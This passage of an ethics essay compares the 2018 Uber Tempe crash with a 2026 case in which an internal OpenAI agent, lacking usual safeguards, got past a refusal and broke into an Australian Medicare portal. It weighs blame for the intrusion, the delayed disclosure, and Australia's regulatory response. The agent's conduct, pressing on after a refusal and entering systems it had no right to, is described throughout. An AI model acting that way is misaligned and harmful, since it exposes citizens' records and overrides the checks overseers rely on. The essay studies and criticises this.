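According to Information Age, the agent was internal and lacked the typical safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Companies add safeguards because they expect that a model without them may do something harmful, so OpenAI could have foreseen that this agent might do harm on the open internet. OpenAI may well have needed to train such a model, but it could have blocked the agent's access to real websites or had it stop after any refusal.

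OpenAI's best excuse is that no staff could have read every run, since the review that found the intrusion covered "billions" of them. This explains why nobody noticed on June 19. It also means OpenAI knew it could not rely on people to catch mistakes, so it had more reason to set automatic limits beforehand.

The delay in telling Australia should be judged separately, because people at OpenAI caused it and the agent had no part in it. They knew about the intrusion by August 12 at the latest and could have reported it that day. Instead, they took another four weeks and then wrote to a public inbox.

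Services Australia also deserves some blame. Its portal had a weakness, its systems didn't detect the intrusion, and its staff were slow to read an important email. These failures don't reduce OpenAI's blame, just as an unlocked door doesn't excuse a burglar, but citizens can fairly expect better protection for government files.

In September, OpenAI apologized for the breach and for its slow response. In October, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic answered questions from the Australian parliament. Both companies said they would welcome laws requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to do so, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. OpenAI's apology and answers are answerability in Kiener's sense, but they do not identify which employees chose to run the agent without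 the usual limits, or which held back the news.

On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. It published the recommendations but not the review's findings, Bot Mutiny reports. It plans to create an AI safety regulator and require companies to report such incidents quickly, with legislation due in 2027. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported that it was unclear whether the intrusion had broken any Australian law. Another report, reposted as HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, stated that the intrusion had broken none, and that federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

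The review also asked the government to consider a new offense of failing to prevent such conduct by an AI system. This offense would suit the moral problem well, because the prosecution would need to show only that the company hadn't taken the precautions the law required, not that it wanted its agent to break in. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, argued that nobody should be able to plead that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

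The verdict on OpenAI would be harsher if its engineers had known about the danger. Suppose that in May they had read the log of an earlier run in which the same agent got past a refusal on a test site, and had then connected the agent to the internet unchanged. They would have been reckless, because they knew about the risk and took it anyway, rather than careless for failing to foresee it. As in the Tempe example, the machine's conduct would be the same.

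### The answers side by side

| Question | Tempe, 2018 | Medicare portal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did people delegate, and what did the machine do unaided? | Driving a mapped route, with emergencies left mainly to the operator | Researching medical spending; the agent chose where to look and how to respond to a refusal |
| Were the aims the machine's own? | No | Probably not |
| Could the machine answer for the act? | No | There is no good evidence that it could |
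| Do the people have an excuse? | A slight one for the operator, none for Uber's main safety decisions | OpenAI didn't intend the intrusion but could have foreseen something like it |
| How does responsibility divide? | Serious blame for the operator and for Uber's managers, some for Arizona | Most blame for OpenAI, separately for the intrusion and the delay, and some for Services Australia |
| Which decision should have stayed with a person? | Whether the car was ready for public roads with one operator | Whether to go on after a refusal |
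| What if one fact were different? | Had she been logging an event, the operator would have a good excuse | Had they seen an earlier warning, OpenAI's engineers would be reckless |

The answers about human judgment differ partly because there is no time to consult a person when a car is about to hit someone. A research task can wait for a reply, so OpenAI would have lost little by making the agent stop and ask.

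The Medicare answers are also less certain than the Tempe ones, because the NTSB published a record accurate to fractions of a second, while the Australian review's findings remain unpublished. If those findings showed that the agent kept opening files after it had the figures it needed, the answer about its aims might have to change. OpenAI would still have no better excuse, because it put an agent without the usual safeguards on the open internet.
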